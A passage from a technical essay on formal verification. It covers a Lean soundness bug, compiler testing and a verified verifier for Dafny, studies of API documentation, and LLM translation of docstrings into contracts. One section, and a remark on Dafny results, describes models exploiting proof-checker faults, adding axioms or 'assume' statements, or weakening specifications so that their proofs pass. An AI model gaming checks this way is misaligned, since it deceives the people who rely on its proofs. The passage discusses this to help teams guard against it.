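The function extracts part of a string. When the requested position was extremely large, the definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the original string. Lean can use compiled code in a proof to speed up a calculation, a method called native evaluation. The proof used the definition to show that the result was empty and native evaluation to show that it was not. Any statement could then be proved from the contradiction.

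Native evaluation adds an axiom to the proof. Lean's command for listing axioms shows it, so anyone who followed the official guide would have seen it. The axiom means that the proof depends on the compiler. It isn't always a sign of cheating, since some of Lean's standard proof tools also use native evaluation. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the bug about three hours after the report, and a fix for the remaining disagreement followed within five days.

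### Faults in Dafny

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls bugs in a verified language's compiler particularly insidious because neither code review nor verification catches them.

Researchers look for such bugs by generating random Dafny programs, as Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) did with a tool called XDsmith in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*. Dafny had compilers for four languages at the time, and they compared the compilers' results, since any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They also tested whether the verifier accepted false claims or rejected true ones. They found 31 bugs in the verifier and compilers. Dafny's developers confirmed all of them, and eight had been fixed by the time the paper appeared. The total is not a count of soundness bugs, because the tests also covered rejections of true claims.

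Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language*, built two more tools that handle more of Dafny. Comparing compilers' outputs can't reveal an error that they all share, so these tools also generate programs whose correct output is known in advance, and modify programs in ways that should not change the output. The tools found 24 compiler bugs that XDsmith could not have found. Nine were soundness issues, in which the compiled program ran but did something different from the source. The work also exposed ambiguities in the document that defines Dafny, and the developers changed it.

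These numbers don't show that Dafny is less reliable than Lean, because the bugs were found in different ways. Researchers tested Dafny with random programs, while people and models found the Lean bugs by looking for ways to prove False. Many of the Dafny bugs were also in the compiler, and the joke about Fermat shows that Lean's compiler can be wrong too. The clearer difference is that a second kernel can recheck a Lean proof, whereas Dafny normally leaves no proof for another program to check.

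### A verified verifier for part of Dafny

Another approach is to prove that the tools are correct. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) did this for part of Dafny in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, using the HOL4 proof assistant. A verification condition generator (VCG) turns code and contracts into proof obligations. They proved that if every obligation from their VCG is true, each method finishes and meets its contract. Their compiler translates Dafny into CakeML, which already has a verified compiler to machine code, and they proved that this translation preserves the program's behaviour.

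Their main example is a function that the computer scientist John McCarthy devised as a test for verifiers:

```
M(n) = n - 10         if n > 100
       M(M(n + 11))   otherwise
```

M's contract is that M(n) is 91 when n ≤ 100 and n − 10 otherwise. The termination proof uses the measure 111 − n, which must fall with every call. It falls by 11 for the inner call. The outer call is harder because its argument is the inner call's result. By the contract, that result is 91 if n ≤ 89, and n + 1 if n is between 90 and 100. Either way, it is greater than n and at most 101, so the measure falls and stays positive.

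This argument uses M's contract while proving it, which is valid only because the measure decreases first. If a generator did not require this decrease, a method that calls itself with the same arguments could be "proved" to satisfy any postcondition. Nezamabadi and colleagues discovered that they needed several smaller checks on assignments only when they tried to prove their rules sound.

The verified subset includes integers, booleans, strings, arrays, loops and methods that call each other. It leaves out classes, algebraic data types (types defined by listing the forms a value can take) and functions used as values. The researchers compiled and ran 18 examples, including a binary search.

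The largest omission is that the generator doesn't yet connect to Z3 or any other SMT solver, so a person has to prove each obligation in HOL4. The researchers did this for M and for a method that swaps two array elements. They also have a linear search with nearly the same postcondition as `Find`, but did not try to prove its obligations because working by hand "does not scale well". The front end that reads the Dafny source is also unverified.

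A proof about a language also depends on describing that language correctly. According to Dafny's manual, a new array contains arbitrary values, but Nezamabadi and colleagues fill it with default values to simplify their proofs. In their system, a programmer could therefore prove properties of a new array that ordinary Dafny doesn't guarantee.

### When a model searches for acceptance

If training rewards a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, an exploit earns the same reward as a valid proof. Rare faults then matter more, because a model that finds a fault honest users would almost never trigger can use it on every theorem it is given. The summer's events show that models can help find such faults and turn them into working exploits.

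People are also less likely to notice a false result if they never read the proof. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. People suspected the Collatz file because its conclusion was sensational, and they would have no such reason to suspect a false proof that `find` is correct.

People reported these bugs openly, and Lean's developers fixed the most serious one within a day. Each fix removes an exploit for everyone who upgrades, and each new checker makes the next exploit harder to build. For most teams, the bigger danger is that a model will pass by much easier means that require no bug in the checker, such as adding an axiom or weakening the specification.

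But repair time is measured from the report, so it doesn't show how long the fault had existed or whether anyone had used it. Proofs that an older kernel accepted also need to be rechecked with current versions of both Lean and nanoda. A team that relies on AI-written proofs should therefore keep the proofs, along with a record of which version of each checker accepted them.

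## What API documentation says that contracts do not

A programming library's application programming interface (API) is the part that other programs may use. API documentation describes its classes and functions one by one, much like a very large collection of docstrings. Two studies from the early 2010s counted the kinds of statement in this documentation, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of it could be replaced by contracts and similar tools. The rest is residual prose, the natural language that a reviewer must still read after every checkable claim has been formalized.

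### Twelve types of knowledge

*Patterns of Knowledge in API Reference Documentation* (Maalej and Robillard, 2013) examines a random sample of 5,574 documentation units, totaling 431,136 words, from Java 6 and Microsoft's .NET 4.0. Each unit is the text about a single class, interface, method or field.

The two researchers developed their categories by taking sentences from the documentation of open-source libraries and writing down the question each one answered. They merged more than 100 questions into 48, then grouped those into 12 types of knowledge. Seventeen trained readers, including the two researchers, then went through the sample. Two readers independently marked whether each type was present in each unit.

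The pairs agreed on about 81% of these judgements. Agreement was 97% for code examples but only 70% for functionality, the most common type, so the count for functionality is the least reliable. Rules based on a sample of the disagreements settled the rest, for example by discounting readers who had often been wrong about a type.

The table gives the results for methods, which are the closest match to functions like `find`.

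| Type of knowledge | What the text does | Java methods | .NET methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Describes what the code does | 70.6% | 68.5% |
| Concepts | Explains terms or ideas from the subject area | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Directives | Specifies what users may or may not do | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Purpose | Gives the reason for an element or a design decision | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Quality | Describes performance, other qualities or internal workings | 2.1% | 1.5% |
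| Control flow | Explains what triggers a call, or the order of calls | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Structure | Describes parts and how elements are related | 14.0% | 17.2% |
| Patterns | Explains how to achieve a particular result | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Code examples | Shows code that uses the element | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| Environment | Covers versions, compatibility and licences | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| References | Points to other documents | 2.6% | 9.7% |
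| Non-information | Adds nothing, for example by repeating the method's name | 45.5% | 53.5% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one unit can contain several types. Classes and interfaces have richer documentation than methods. In Java, 21% of them have a statement of purpose and 17% have an explanation of a concept, compared with about 5% of methods for each.

About half the methods have some text that tells the reader nothing. A team can delete this text without replacing it, so the estimate below excludes it.

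*On Using Machine Learning to Identify Knowledge in API Reference Documentation* (2019) tries to detect the same 12 types automatically. *What do class comments tell us?* (2020) classifies class comments in Pharo, a version of Smalltalk, and finds warnings, observations and contracts that an earlier classification of Java comments had not reported. *Speculative Analysis for Quality Assessment of Code Comments* (2021) extends the work to Python and Java, and reports that class comments contain kinds of information that coding guidelines don't suggest. The last two papers study class comments, so the 2013 figures remain the better guide to functions.

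### What the word "must" introduces

Directives look like the easiest type to turn into contracts. Monperrus, Eichberg and colleagues studied them in *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?* (2012), which covers JFace (a user interface toolkit), Apache Commons Collections and parts of Java's standard library. They searched the documentation for words such as "must", "should", "only" and "thread", and read a sample of the matches by hand. They found 4,253 directives of 23 kinds in the documentation of 4,561 API elements. The table groups these into broader kinds.

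| What the directive is about | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, results and exceptions | 1,583 | 37% |
| The state of an object, or the order of calls | 394 | 9% |
| Subclasses | 1,129 | 27% |
| Better alternatives | 393 | 9% |
| Threads | 176 | 4% |
| Anything else | 578 | 14% |

Most directives in the top row fit an ordinary contract. For example, the requirement that a port number be between 0 and 65535 becomes 0 ≤ port ≤ 65535. Many directives about the order of calls fit too. If a class combines several comparison rules, the programmer must add at least one rule before calling `compare`, so the precondition is that the number of rules is greater than zero.

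Some instructions in API documentation cover what the caller should do after the call, which a precondition can't describe. Java's documentation for renaming a file says that callers should always check whether the renaming succeeded. In Rust, a programmer can mark a function with `must_use`, and the compiler then warns about calls that ignore the result.

Some directives are too vague to formalize as they stand. Monperrus and colleagues advise writers to avoid "should", because a caller who reads that a method "should not return null" still doesn't know whether to test for null. Anyone turning that sentence into a postcondition would have to decide whether the method may ever return null.

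Of the 593 directives that forbid null, 531 come from Commons Collections, where writers often copied the same text. Without that library, the share in the top row falls from 37% to 27%. Usually only one person read each passage, and the team did not measure how often two readers would have agreed.

Monperrus and colleagues also report that 66.5% of the elements they analysed had at least one directive, whereas Maalej and Robillard found directives in only about a tenth of methods. The figures probably differ mainly because Monperrus's team read only passages containing words they expected to introduce directives. They also counted statements about results and exceptions, which the later study may have classified as functionality.

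### Four groups

The 12 types can be sorted by what could replace them, although the boundaries are rough.

| Possible replacement | Types of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Ordinary contracts and types | Functionality, most directives, some structure |
| Specialized tools | Quality, control flow, directives about threads |
| None for the link between a symbol and the world | Concepts, including units and the meaning of fields |
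| None for the explanation | Purpose, patterns, code examples, environment, references |

A few items in the last row can be partly checked. Python and Rust have tools that run the code examples in documentation and report any that fail. This keeps the examples up to date, but readers still need them to see how people normally use the function.

### Running time and memory

An ordinary contract can express the docstring's claim about logarithmic time if the program counts its own steps. Let `steps` be a ghost variable that starts at 0 and increases by 1 on each pass of the loop in `find`. Each pass leaves at most half of the remaining range, so this invariant holds at the start of every pass:

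(hi − lo) × 2^steps ≤ n

A new pass begins only if hi − lo is at least 1, so at that moment 2^steps ≤ n. The pass then adds 1 to `steps`. When the function returns, this postcondition therefore holds:

steps = 0 or 2^(steps − 1) ≤ n

For an array of a million elements, it limits the search to 20 passes, because 2^19 is less than a million and 2^20 is more. It also rules out the left-to-right search that the Dafny contract allowed.

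The proof assumes that each pass takes roughly the same time and that the programmer has counted every slow operation. A specialized tool, Resource Aware ML, can do the counting for programs written in OCaml. It computes upper limits on the number of steps a program takes. To do this, it gives each piece of input data an allowance of steps, deducts every operation from it, and uses a solver to find an allowance that is large enough. The limits are polynomials, such as 3n + 2 or n², so the tool can't express the logarithm in this docstring.

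StackAnalyzer, a commercial tool from AbsInt, calculates the most stack memory that an embedded program can use. If a function calls itself, the programmer may have to supply a limit on how deep the calls can go. Nobody had established such a limit for the Verdi function that ran out of stack memory.

### Threads

Rust's compiler already enforces the fourth sentence of the docstring in ordinary code. C++ programmers can get part of the same protection from Clang's Thread Safety Analysis. Suppose a class contains the array of prices and a lock, `mu`, which many threads can hold for reading but only one can hold for writing. The programmer marks the array with `GUARDED_BY(mu)` and `find` with `REQUIRES_SHARED(mu)`. Clang then warns if code writes to the array without holding `mu` for writing, or calls `find` without holding `mu` at all.

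These marks replace the docstring's general warning with a rule about a particular lock. Clang checks only the data that someone has marked, and it can miss writes that reach the array through a pointer it doesn't track.

### Why secrecy takes two executions

Information flow concerns which inputs can influence which outputs. None of the six sentences about `find` covers this, but documentation often does, for example by stating that an error message won't reveal a password.

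Suppose a shop has a function `quote(quantity, cost)`, where the customer chooses the quantity and the cost is what the shop paid, which is secret. The documentation says that the quote doesn't reveal the cost. If `quote(3, 500)` returns 2,100, that execution alone doesn't show whether the documentation is correct. If `quote(3, 400)` also returns 2,100, the customer can't tell the two costs apart. If it returns 1,800, the quote depends on the cost, and the customer may be able to infer something about the cost from it.

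The claim is therefore about pairs of executions. Whatever the two costs are:

quantity₁ = quantity₂ ⇒ result₁ = result₂

This condition is called noninterference. A postcondition can't express it directly, because a postcondition accepts or rejects each execution separately. Suppose the only input is a secret that is 0 or 1. A program that always returns 0 reveals nothing about the secret, and neither does one that always returns 1. A postcondition that allows both programs must accept all four combinations of secret and result, so it also accepts a program that returns the secret.

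A stronger postcondition can rule out the leak indirectly. If the result must equal 700 × quantity, it cannot depend on the cost. But this also fixes the price, whereas the documentation only guaranteed that the cost would stay secret.

Another way, called self-composition, is to put two renamed copies of the function's body in one program, give them the same quantity and different costs, and use an ordinary verifier to prove that the results are equal. The proofs can be hard because the verifier has to relate the loops in one copy to those in the other.

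SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification, uses a cheaper method. The programmer lists the inputs that may affect each output:

```
Depends => (Quote'Result => Quantity, null => Cost)
```

The second part means that the cost affects nothing. SPARK checks this by tracing how values pass through the code. The check is conservative, so it would reject a function that added `Cost - Cost` to the result, even though this never changes the result. Like the condition on pairs of executions above, the check covers results but not running time. If `quote` takes longer when the cost is higher, a customer who times it can still learn something about the cost.

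### What the numbers stand for

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers on software requirements, have a name for statements like "Values are prices in cents". Zave recalls that before they developed their account, they felt unable to write meaningful specifications. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, summarizes two of the terms in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering":

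- A designation is an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the world.
- A definition is a formal description of a term that uses other defined or designated terms.

For the price list, they might look like this:

- Designation: Price(p, c) means that product p costs a customer c cents, including tax.
- Definition: Cheap(p) means that Price(p, c) is true for some c below 500.

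A machine can replace Cheap with its definition wherever it occurs, but it can't do the same for Price. If the team defined Price in terms of a net price and a tax rate, it would have to say what those two stand for. A team can designate only a few basic terms and define everything else from them, but it will always need some designations because the definitions have to stop somewhere. Names in a specification, such as `prices`, often act as very short designations.

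Types can stop programmers from mixing units. In F#, for example, a programmer can attach a unit to a number, and the compiler rejects a program that adds cents to euros. But when a bare number arrives from a file or a sensor, the programmer still has to attach the right unit. If the file contains euros and the programmer labels them as cents, the compiler can't detect the mistake.

Some directives look like simple conditions but contain a designation problem. Java's documentation requires the name of an HTTP cookie to conform to RFC 2965, a standard written in English. A contract can refer to a formal version of that standard, but a person has to compare the formal version with the English text, as with the DEFLATE format in lean-zip.

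### The six sentences sorted

| Sentence about `find` | What can replace it | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the position of key, or −1 | Ordinary contract | The postcondition |
| The array must be sorted | Ordinary contract | The precondition |
| Takes logarithmic time | Ghost counter or cost analysis | steps = 0 or 2^(steps − 1) ≤ n |
| Unsafe while another thread writes | Thread checker | Rust's borrowing rules, or `REQUIRES_SHARED(mu)` |
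| Values are prices in cents | Nothing for the meaning | A `Cents` type can prevent mixing |
| Exists because an older version overflowed | Nothing for the history | Bounded integers, and a proof that no sum overflows |

Ordinary contracts therefore replace two of the six sentences, and specialized tools bring the total to four. The last two are each partly checkable, but someone still has to read them.

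### An estimate for real documentation

The published frequencies measure how often each type of knowledge occurs, but not how much of it could be turned into machine-checked conditions. Estimating that share requires assumptions, and the table gives a cautious set and a generous set.

| Type of knowledge | Replaceable, cautious | Replaceable, generous |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 50% | 90% |
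| Directives | 37% | 82% |
| Quality and control flow | None | All |
| Structure | None | 50% |
| All other types | None | None |

The figures for directives come from counts by Monperrus and colleagues. The cautious figure includes only directives about arguments, results and exceptions. The generous figure includes all directives except advice about alternatives and the kinds they labelled miscellaneous. The other percentages are guesses, and the guess for functionality matters most because that type is so common.

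The calculation also treats each appearance of a type in a documentation unit as one item of equal size, and leaves out non-information. On average, 1,000 Java methods then have 1,240 items, of which 706 describe functionality and 109 are directives. Under the cautious assumptions, contracts replace 353 of the first and about 40 of the second. That is 393 out of 1,240, or 32%. The same method gives these ranges:

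| Documentation | Java | .NET |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 32–70% | 26–59% |
| Classes and interfaces | 18–48% | 17–45% |

Contracts could replace between 25% and 70% of the informative content in method documentation, leaving 30% to 75% as prose. For classes and interfaces, at least half would remain. In the docstring of `find`, two to four of the six sentences would remain, which is within the range for Java methods.

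The lower half of these ranges seems more realistic for general-purpose libraries. A sentence such as "opens a window" describes functionality, but writing a contract for it requires a formal model of the screen. A library of sorting and searching routines might come closer to the top. The readers recorded only whether a type of information was present, so a single sentence counted as much as a page, and counting words instead could change the result. The calculation also ignores the new prose that a verified program needs, such as a list of what its proof assumes.

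### Rare sentences that matter

These percentages don't measure how much a reader would lose if a sentence were removed. In the sample of Monperrus and colleagues, directives that forbid null outnumber directives about threads by 593 to 176. But a programmer who passes null by mistake usually gets an error at once, probably during testing, while one who ignores a warning about threads gets an intermittent fault that is hard to find. A reader who overlooks a sentence saying that null is allowed only misses a feature.

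In *Recommending Reference API Documentation*, Robillard and Chhetri label each passage as indispensable, valuable or neither for a programmer who has already decided to use the API element it describes. They do this because useful information can be buried in irrelevant text or attached to an element where nobody would look for it.

The sentence about cents is short and belongs to a rare type, but a mistake about it can affect every result. Suppose a programmer thinks the prices are in euros and calls `find(prices, 5)` to look for a product that costs €5. If nothing costs five cents, `find` returns −1, as its contract requires, and the shop tells the customer that it has no such product. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied figures in pound-force seconds to software written for newton-seconds. The written specification for the data required metric units,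 but nothing enforced it.

A team deciding what to formalize should therefore consider what happens if a reader gets each claim wrong, as well as how many claims of that kind there are. The null checks that dominated the contracts in the 21 projects Estler and colleagues studied take little effort to write, but they mostly prevent mistakes that programmers would soon have noticed.

### Is the rationale dispensable?

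The last sentence of the docstring may not seem to need a replacement. A caller can use `find` correctly without knowing why someone wrote it. A programmer who changes `find` can run the verifier, which will reject a change that brings back the overflow if the program uses bounded integers. On this view, reasons are useful during design and can be discarded once the program has a complete contract.

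David Parnas, an early advocate of formal design documents, offers some support. *Precise Documentation* blames the poor state of software mainly on a failure to produce good design documentation. It says that most developers think of documentation as wordy introductory descriptions that "nobody wanted to write and nobody trusts", while engineers in older fields think of blueprints, circuit diagrams and mathematical specifications. Parnas and Madey (1995) add that professional engineers prepare and analyse such documents before they build anything, then refer to them throughout construction.

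This argument supports replacing vague descriptions with exact ones, but the reasons for a design can still be useful. Parnas explains in *A Rational Design Process* that design documents should also guide the programmers who later maintain the software, and those programmers have to choose between possible changes.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that this choice depends on knowledge that documents can't hold. He calls it the programmers' theory of the program. Someone who has the theory can do three things that go beyond the documentation:

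- explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world
- justify why each part is the way it is
- see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where a change belongs

His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, the documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored features of the existing design that the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

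Better contracts would probably not have prevented this. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, only some of which fit the design. A verifier would also accept the ones that don't fit.

But the same example also weakens the case for written reasons, because the second group had them and they weren't enough. Naur says that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and he recommends that a new team usually start again instead. If he is right, a sentence of rationale in a docstring can help a reader build a theory of the program, but it can't preserve the original one.

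His conclusion is stronger than his evidence, which is two cases he knew first-hand or heard about from people involved. AWS's replacement of its old authorization engine is only a partial counterexample, because the team wanted to keep the engine's behaviour and didn't need to know the reasons for most of it.

Maalej and Robillard found a statement of purpose in only about 5% of methods, so a team that replaced its function documentation with contracts would lose few written reasons. In most cases the reasons were already somewhere else, such as in the programmers' memories.

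Documenting why `find` exists helps a programmer decide whether to keep it, which no contract covers. Suppose the standard library's search function no longer overflows. Both functions now meet the same contract, so verification can't help her choose between them. If the documentation says that `find` exists only because of the old overflow, she can delete it. Otherwise, she has to guess whether it also serves some other purpose, and the safe choice is to keep maintaining it.

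## From docstring to postcondition with a language model

Contracts could replace a good part of most API documentation, but someone has to write them. Researchers have tried to translate existing comments into contracts automatically, first with patterns and grammar, and more recently with language models.

### Jdoctor: translation by pattern and grammar

Javadoc, the standard format for comments on Java methods, uses tags to separate the descriptions of each parameter, the result and each exception. *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018) presents Jdoctor, a tool that turns these comments into conditions that Java can run. The table adapts an example from the researchers' poster about a method that lists a vertex's neighbours in a graph. The right column shows what the translated conditions might look like.

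| Tag | Comment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `@param` | The vertex must not be null | `vertex != null` |
| `@return` | The neighbours, not empty | `!result.isEmpty()` |
| `@throws` | If the vertex is not in the graph | The method throws an exception if `!contains(vertex)` |

Jdoctor can translate "must not be null" with a fixed pattern. To translate the exception's condition, it has to match the words "in the graph" to a method that tests for this, so it also compares comments with the code by wording and meaning.

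Blasi and colleagues evaluated Jdoctor on six projects and 829 translations. Of the conditions it produced, 91% were correct. This figure doesn't count comments for which it produced nothing. The conditions also helped Randoop, a test generator, find more defects with fewer false alarms.

Jdoctor depended on Javadoc's structure, so it could not handle requirements written in ordinary paragraphs. The docstring of `find` has no tags, so someone would have to rewrite it before Jdoctor could use it. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* that earlier tools either needed structured input or produced only a few kinds of condition, such as those about null values and exceptions.

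### Measuring a generated postcondition

A language model doesn't need tags to turn a docstring into a postcondition. Endres and colleagues gave three models the docstrings of 164 short Python problems and asked for postconditions written as `assert` statements, a task they call nl2postcond. The models are now old, but later studies still use the work as a baseline.

They counted a postcondition as correct if a correct program satisfied it on every test, with 775 tests per problem on average. But `assert True` would also pass, so they needed a measure of strength. They had GPT-3.5 write 400 solutions to each problem, half of them with deliberate errors, and kept the faulty ones that failed different sets of tests. This left a median of 55 faulty programs per problem. The strength of a correct postcondition is:

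strength = (faulty programs that violate it on at least one test) / (all faulty programs)

The table gives results for prompts that contained the docstring but no solution. The model was told to write a postcondition covering the whole function in the "full" prompt, and one covering a single aspect in the "simple" prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Postconditions that were correct | Problems with a correct one in ten tries | Average strength |
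|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Full | 63% | 88% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | Simple | 77% | 96% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | Full | 46% | 87% | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | Simple | 55% | 87% | 0.55 |
| StarChat | Full | 21% | 82% | 0.24 |
| StarChat | Simple | 25% | 85% | 0.24 |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions more often, but they caught far fewer faults. Nearly half of the 900 postconditions the researchers labelled by hand included a type check on the result. Type checks caught only 27% of the faulty programs on average, whereas equations that specified part of the result caught 89%. Adding the correct program to the prompt did not significantly change how often the postconditions were correct.

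### One docstring, two readings

One of the 164 problems asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. The docstring doesn't make clear whether to remove every copy of a repeated number or to keep one. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the result could therefore be [1, 3, 4] or [1, 2, 3, 4]. GPT-4 produced a postcondition for each reading. With shorter variable names, they are:

```
assert len(set(xs)) == len(set(result))
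assert all(xs.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

The `len` line requires the input and the result to have the same number of distinct values. The input has four (1, 2, 3 and 4), so [1, 2, 3, 4] passes and [1, 3, 4] fails. The `count` line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. Since 2 occurs twice, [1, 2, 3, 4] fails and [1, 3, 4] passes. The programmer wanted to remove every copy of a repeated number, so only the `count` line is correct.

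Both lines are weak, however. The `count` line accepts an empty list, and the `len` line accepts [5, 6, 7, 8]. A complete postcondition for the intended reading would be:

```
assert result == [x for x in xs if xs.count(x) == 1]
```

This also requires the remaining numbers to stay in their original order. A reviewer therefore has to check that the condition follows the right reading of the docstring and that it requires enough.

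### Sixty-four real bugs

Endres and colleagues also tried the simple prompt on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. They used 525 bugs, whose fixes changed 840 methods. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the fixed method but failed at least one on the faulty version.

The postconditions caught 64 bugs, or 12% of the total, across two models and two kinds of prompt. GPT-4's postconditions caught 35 when the prompt contained the comments and some surrounding code, and 47 when it also contained the faulty method. StarChat's caught 19 and 24, respectively.

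One bug was in a method that wraps text. According to its Javadoc, the parameter `width` is the number of characters to display per line, but the method indented every line after the first without leaving room for the extra spaces. Without seeing the method's code, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that exposed the bug by requiring that no line be longer than `width`.

These figures depend on having the repaired code. About half of GPT-4's postconditions that compiled failed a test on the repaired method, so they were wrong. A programmer looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version to filter them out with, and would have to investigate many false alarms. The approach also had no postconditions for exceptions, which Jdoctor covered, so it missed most bugs in which a method throws the wrong exception or fails to throw one.

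### Scoring a Dafny specification against tests

Python can run the postconditions above, but many Dafny conditions, such as those about every integer, can't be run. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) scores them with the verifier instead. This method needs tests with known answers but doesn't need a correct program.

For each test, with input i and expected output o, he replaces the body of the method with code that simply assigns these values. Dafny then has to prove the postcondition Q:

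{true} x := i; y := o {Q(x, y)}

If the proof succeeds for every test, the specification accepts all the correct outputs. Lahiri then changes each output in up to five ways and runs the verifier again. The score is the share of altered outputs for which the proof fails.

He applied this to specifications that researchers in an earlier study had labelled by hand as strong, weak or wrong. One was for a method that finds the elements two arrays share. GPT-4's postcondition required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats, and the researchers had labelled it strong. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5]. The postcondition rejects [6] but accepts [4] and [5], because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. The postcondition scored 0.6. Changing "implies" to "if and only if" in one line would correct it.

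Another specification was for removing duplicates, which GPT-4 had interpreted as keeping one copy of each repeated element. The dataset included only programs that Dafny had proved against their specifications, so this program had passed verification despite doing the wrong thing. A human had labeled the specification wrong, and it also failed Lahiri's test.

The scores mostly agreed with the human labels, and Lahiri found at least three specifications that were labelled strong but were too weak. He also found mistakes in the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25, so the correct specification failed.

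Lahiri's tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications. Many of the failures came from its simple way of reading Dafny files, but others came from the limits of the solver. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, the solver has to check every smaller number that might divide it, and it may not try them all. Because the solver can fail to prove something true, a failed proof doesn't strictly show that a specification rejects an altered output. Lahiri argues that it is strong evidence, because the same specification has just passed with the right output.

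A low score can also be misleading when several answers are right. Suppose a test of `find` searches [5, 5] for 5 and expects 0. The contract also allows 1, so if the tool changes the output to 1, the contract's score drops because it accepts that output. The method scores only postconditions, so it wouldn't detect that a contract had left out the requirement that the array be sorted.

### Two models and 110 Dafny programs

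Newer models can write all the annotations Dafny needs. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed the contracts, invariants and hints from 110 short Dafny programs. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, the correct code, a description in comments, and tests, followed by the verifier's error messages after each failure. The models succeeded on 47.3% of the programs at the first attempt and 98.2% within eight attempts.

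The tests in these programs are assertions that Dafny tries to prove from the contract alone, ignoring the method's body. One of the programs is a linear search, which does the same job as `find` on an unsorted array. In one attempt, Claude wrote a postcondition equivalent to this:

```
ensures r == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
ensures r >= 0  ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
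```

The code satisfies both lines, so the body verifies. But a method that always returned −2 would satisfy them too. One test searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for 0 and asserts that the result is −1. Dafny can't prove the assertion because the contract doesn't rule out −2. The missing line is `-1 <= r < a.Length`, which the contract for `Find` includes.

In another attempt, Claude added a postcondition that `r` is the first position where `key` occurs, although the comment specified only a position where it occurs. The code does return the first position, so the body verified and all the ordinary tests passed. To catch the mismatch, the researchers added a test that should fail, asserting that a search for 3 in the same array returns 0. With the extra postcondition, Dafny could prove the assertion, which showed that the contract was too strong.

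Faria and colleagues compared the final contracts with ones written by experts and found that 106 of the 110 were logically equivalent. Of the other four, one promised too much and three required too little of the caller. In one of those three, the description required a non-empty array, but the model left this out, apparently because it followed the code, which also handled empty arrays. This did little harm here because the code was correct.

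The 98.2% figure measures success at proofs as well as translation. The experts' versions of the two programs that neither model solved needed four and ten lemmas. The programs tested were also short. The researchers recommend that a person inspect the results, because a program may pass verification only because the model added an `assume` statement or simplified the code.

### Expecto: prose and three examples

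Lee and Heo (2026) tested something closer to pure translation in *Expecto*. For programming problems, their tool gives a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the description but no solution, and checks the resulting specification against three pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The model first writes an outline that refers to conditions it hasn't yet defined, then defines them one at a time.

In one problem, a bomb destroys every wall in one row and one column of a grid, and the program must output a position where the bomb would destroy all the walls. The description doesn't specify whether rows and columns are numbered from 0 or from 1. In the example, the grid has a single cell containing a wall, and the answer is (1, 1). If the model defines a valid row x in a grid of n rows by 0 ≤ x < n, the condition for this example becomes 0 ≤ 1 < 1, which is false. An SMT solver can reject the definition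 before the model has written the rest of the specification. "Position" in the docstring of `find` has the same ambiguity, and one example would resolve it.

Lee and Heo counted a specification as successful if it accepted every correct output and rejected more than half of the incorrect ones. Expecto succeeded on 103 of 164 basic problems and 59 of 127 harder ones from programming competitions. The better of the two nl2postcond prompts succeeded on 86 and 24. Without its check against the three examples, Expecto succeeded on only 93 and 40.

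On Defects4J, the prompts contained each method's Javadoc and source code. Expecto's specifications accepted all the passing tests and caught the bug for 42 of 501 methods, compared with 14 for the better nl2postcond prompt. For another 401 methods, Expecto's specifications accepted the passing tests but missed the bug.

One bug that Expecto caught was an integer overflow in a method that computes binomial coefficients, the number of ways to choose k items from n. The method's Javadoc gives 66 as the largest n for which every coefficient fits in a 64-bit integer. Lee and Heo describe Expecto's specification as accurate, but it requires the method to return nothing for any n above 66. There are 67 ways to choose one item from 67, for example, and the method should return 67, as its code does. The specification caught a real bug even though the model had treated the largest n for which every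 coefficient fits as the largest n for which any coefficient fits.

### VeriFast and the cost of informal contracts

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) directly compares prose with formal contracts. VeriFast is the separation-logic verifier that contributors used on Rust's linked lists. The researchers gave 303 working C functions, without tests, to three models. Each function came in three versions, with its contract in English, in VeriFast's notation, or in that notation with extra details needed for the proof. The models had to supply whatever was missing.

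| Contract in the prompt | Functions verified | Contracts equivalent or stronger in the output |
|---|---|---|
| English | 24.6% | 83% |
| Formal | 29.5% | 97% |
| Formal, with extra details | 39.9% | 97% |

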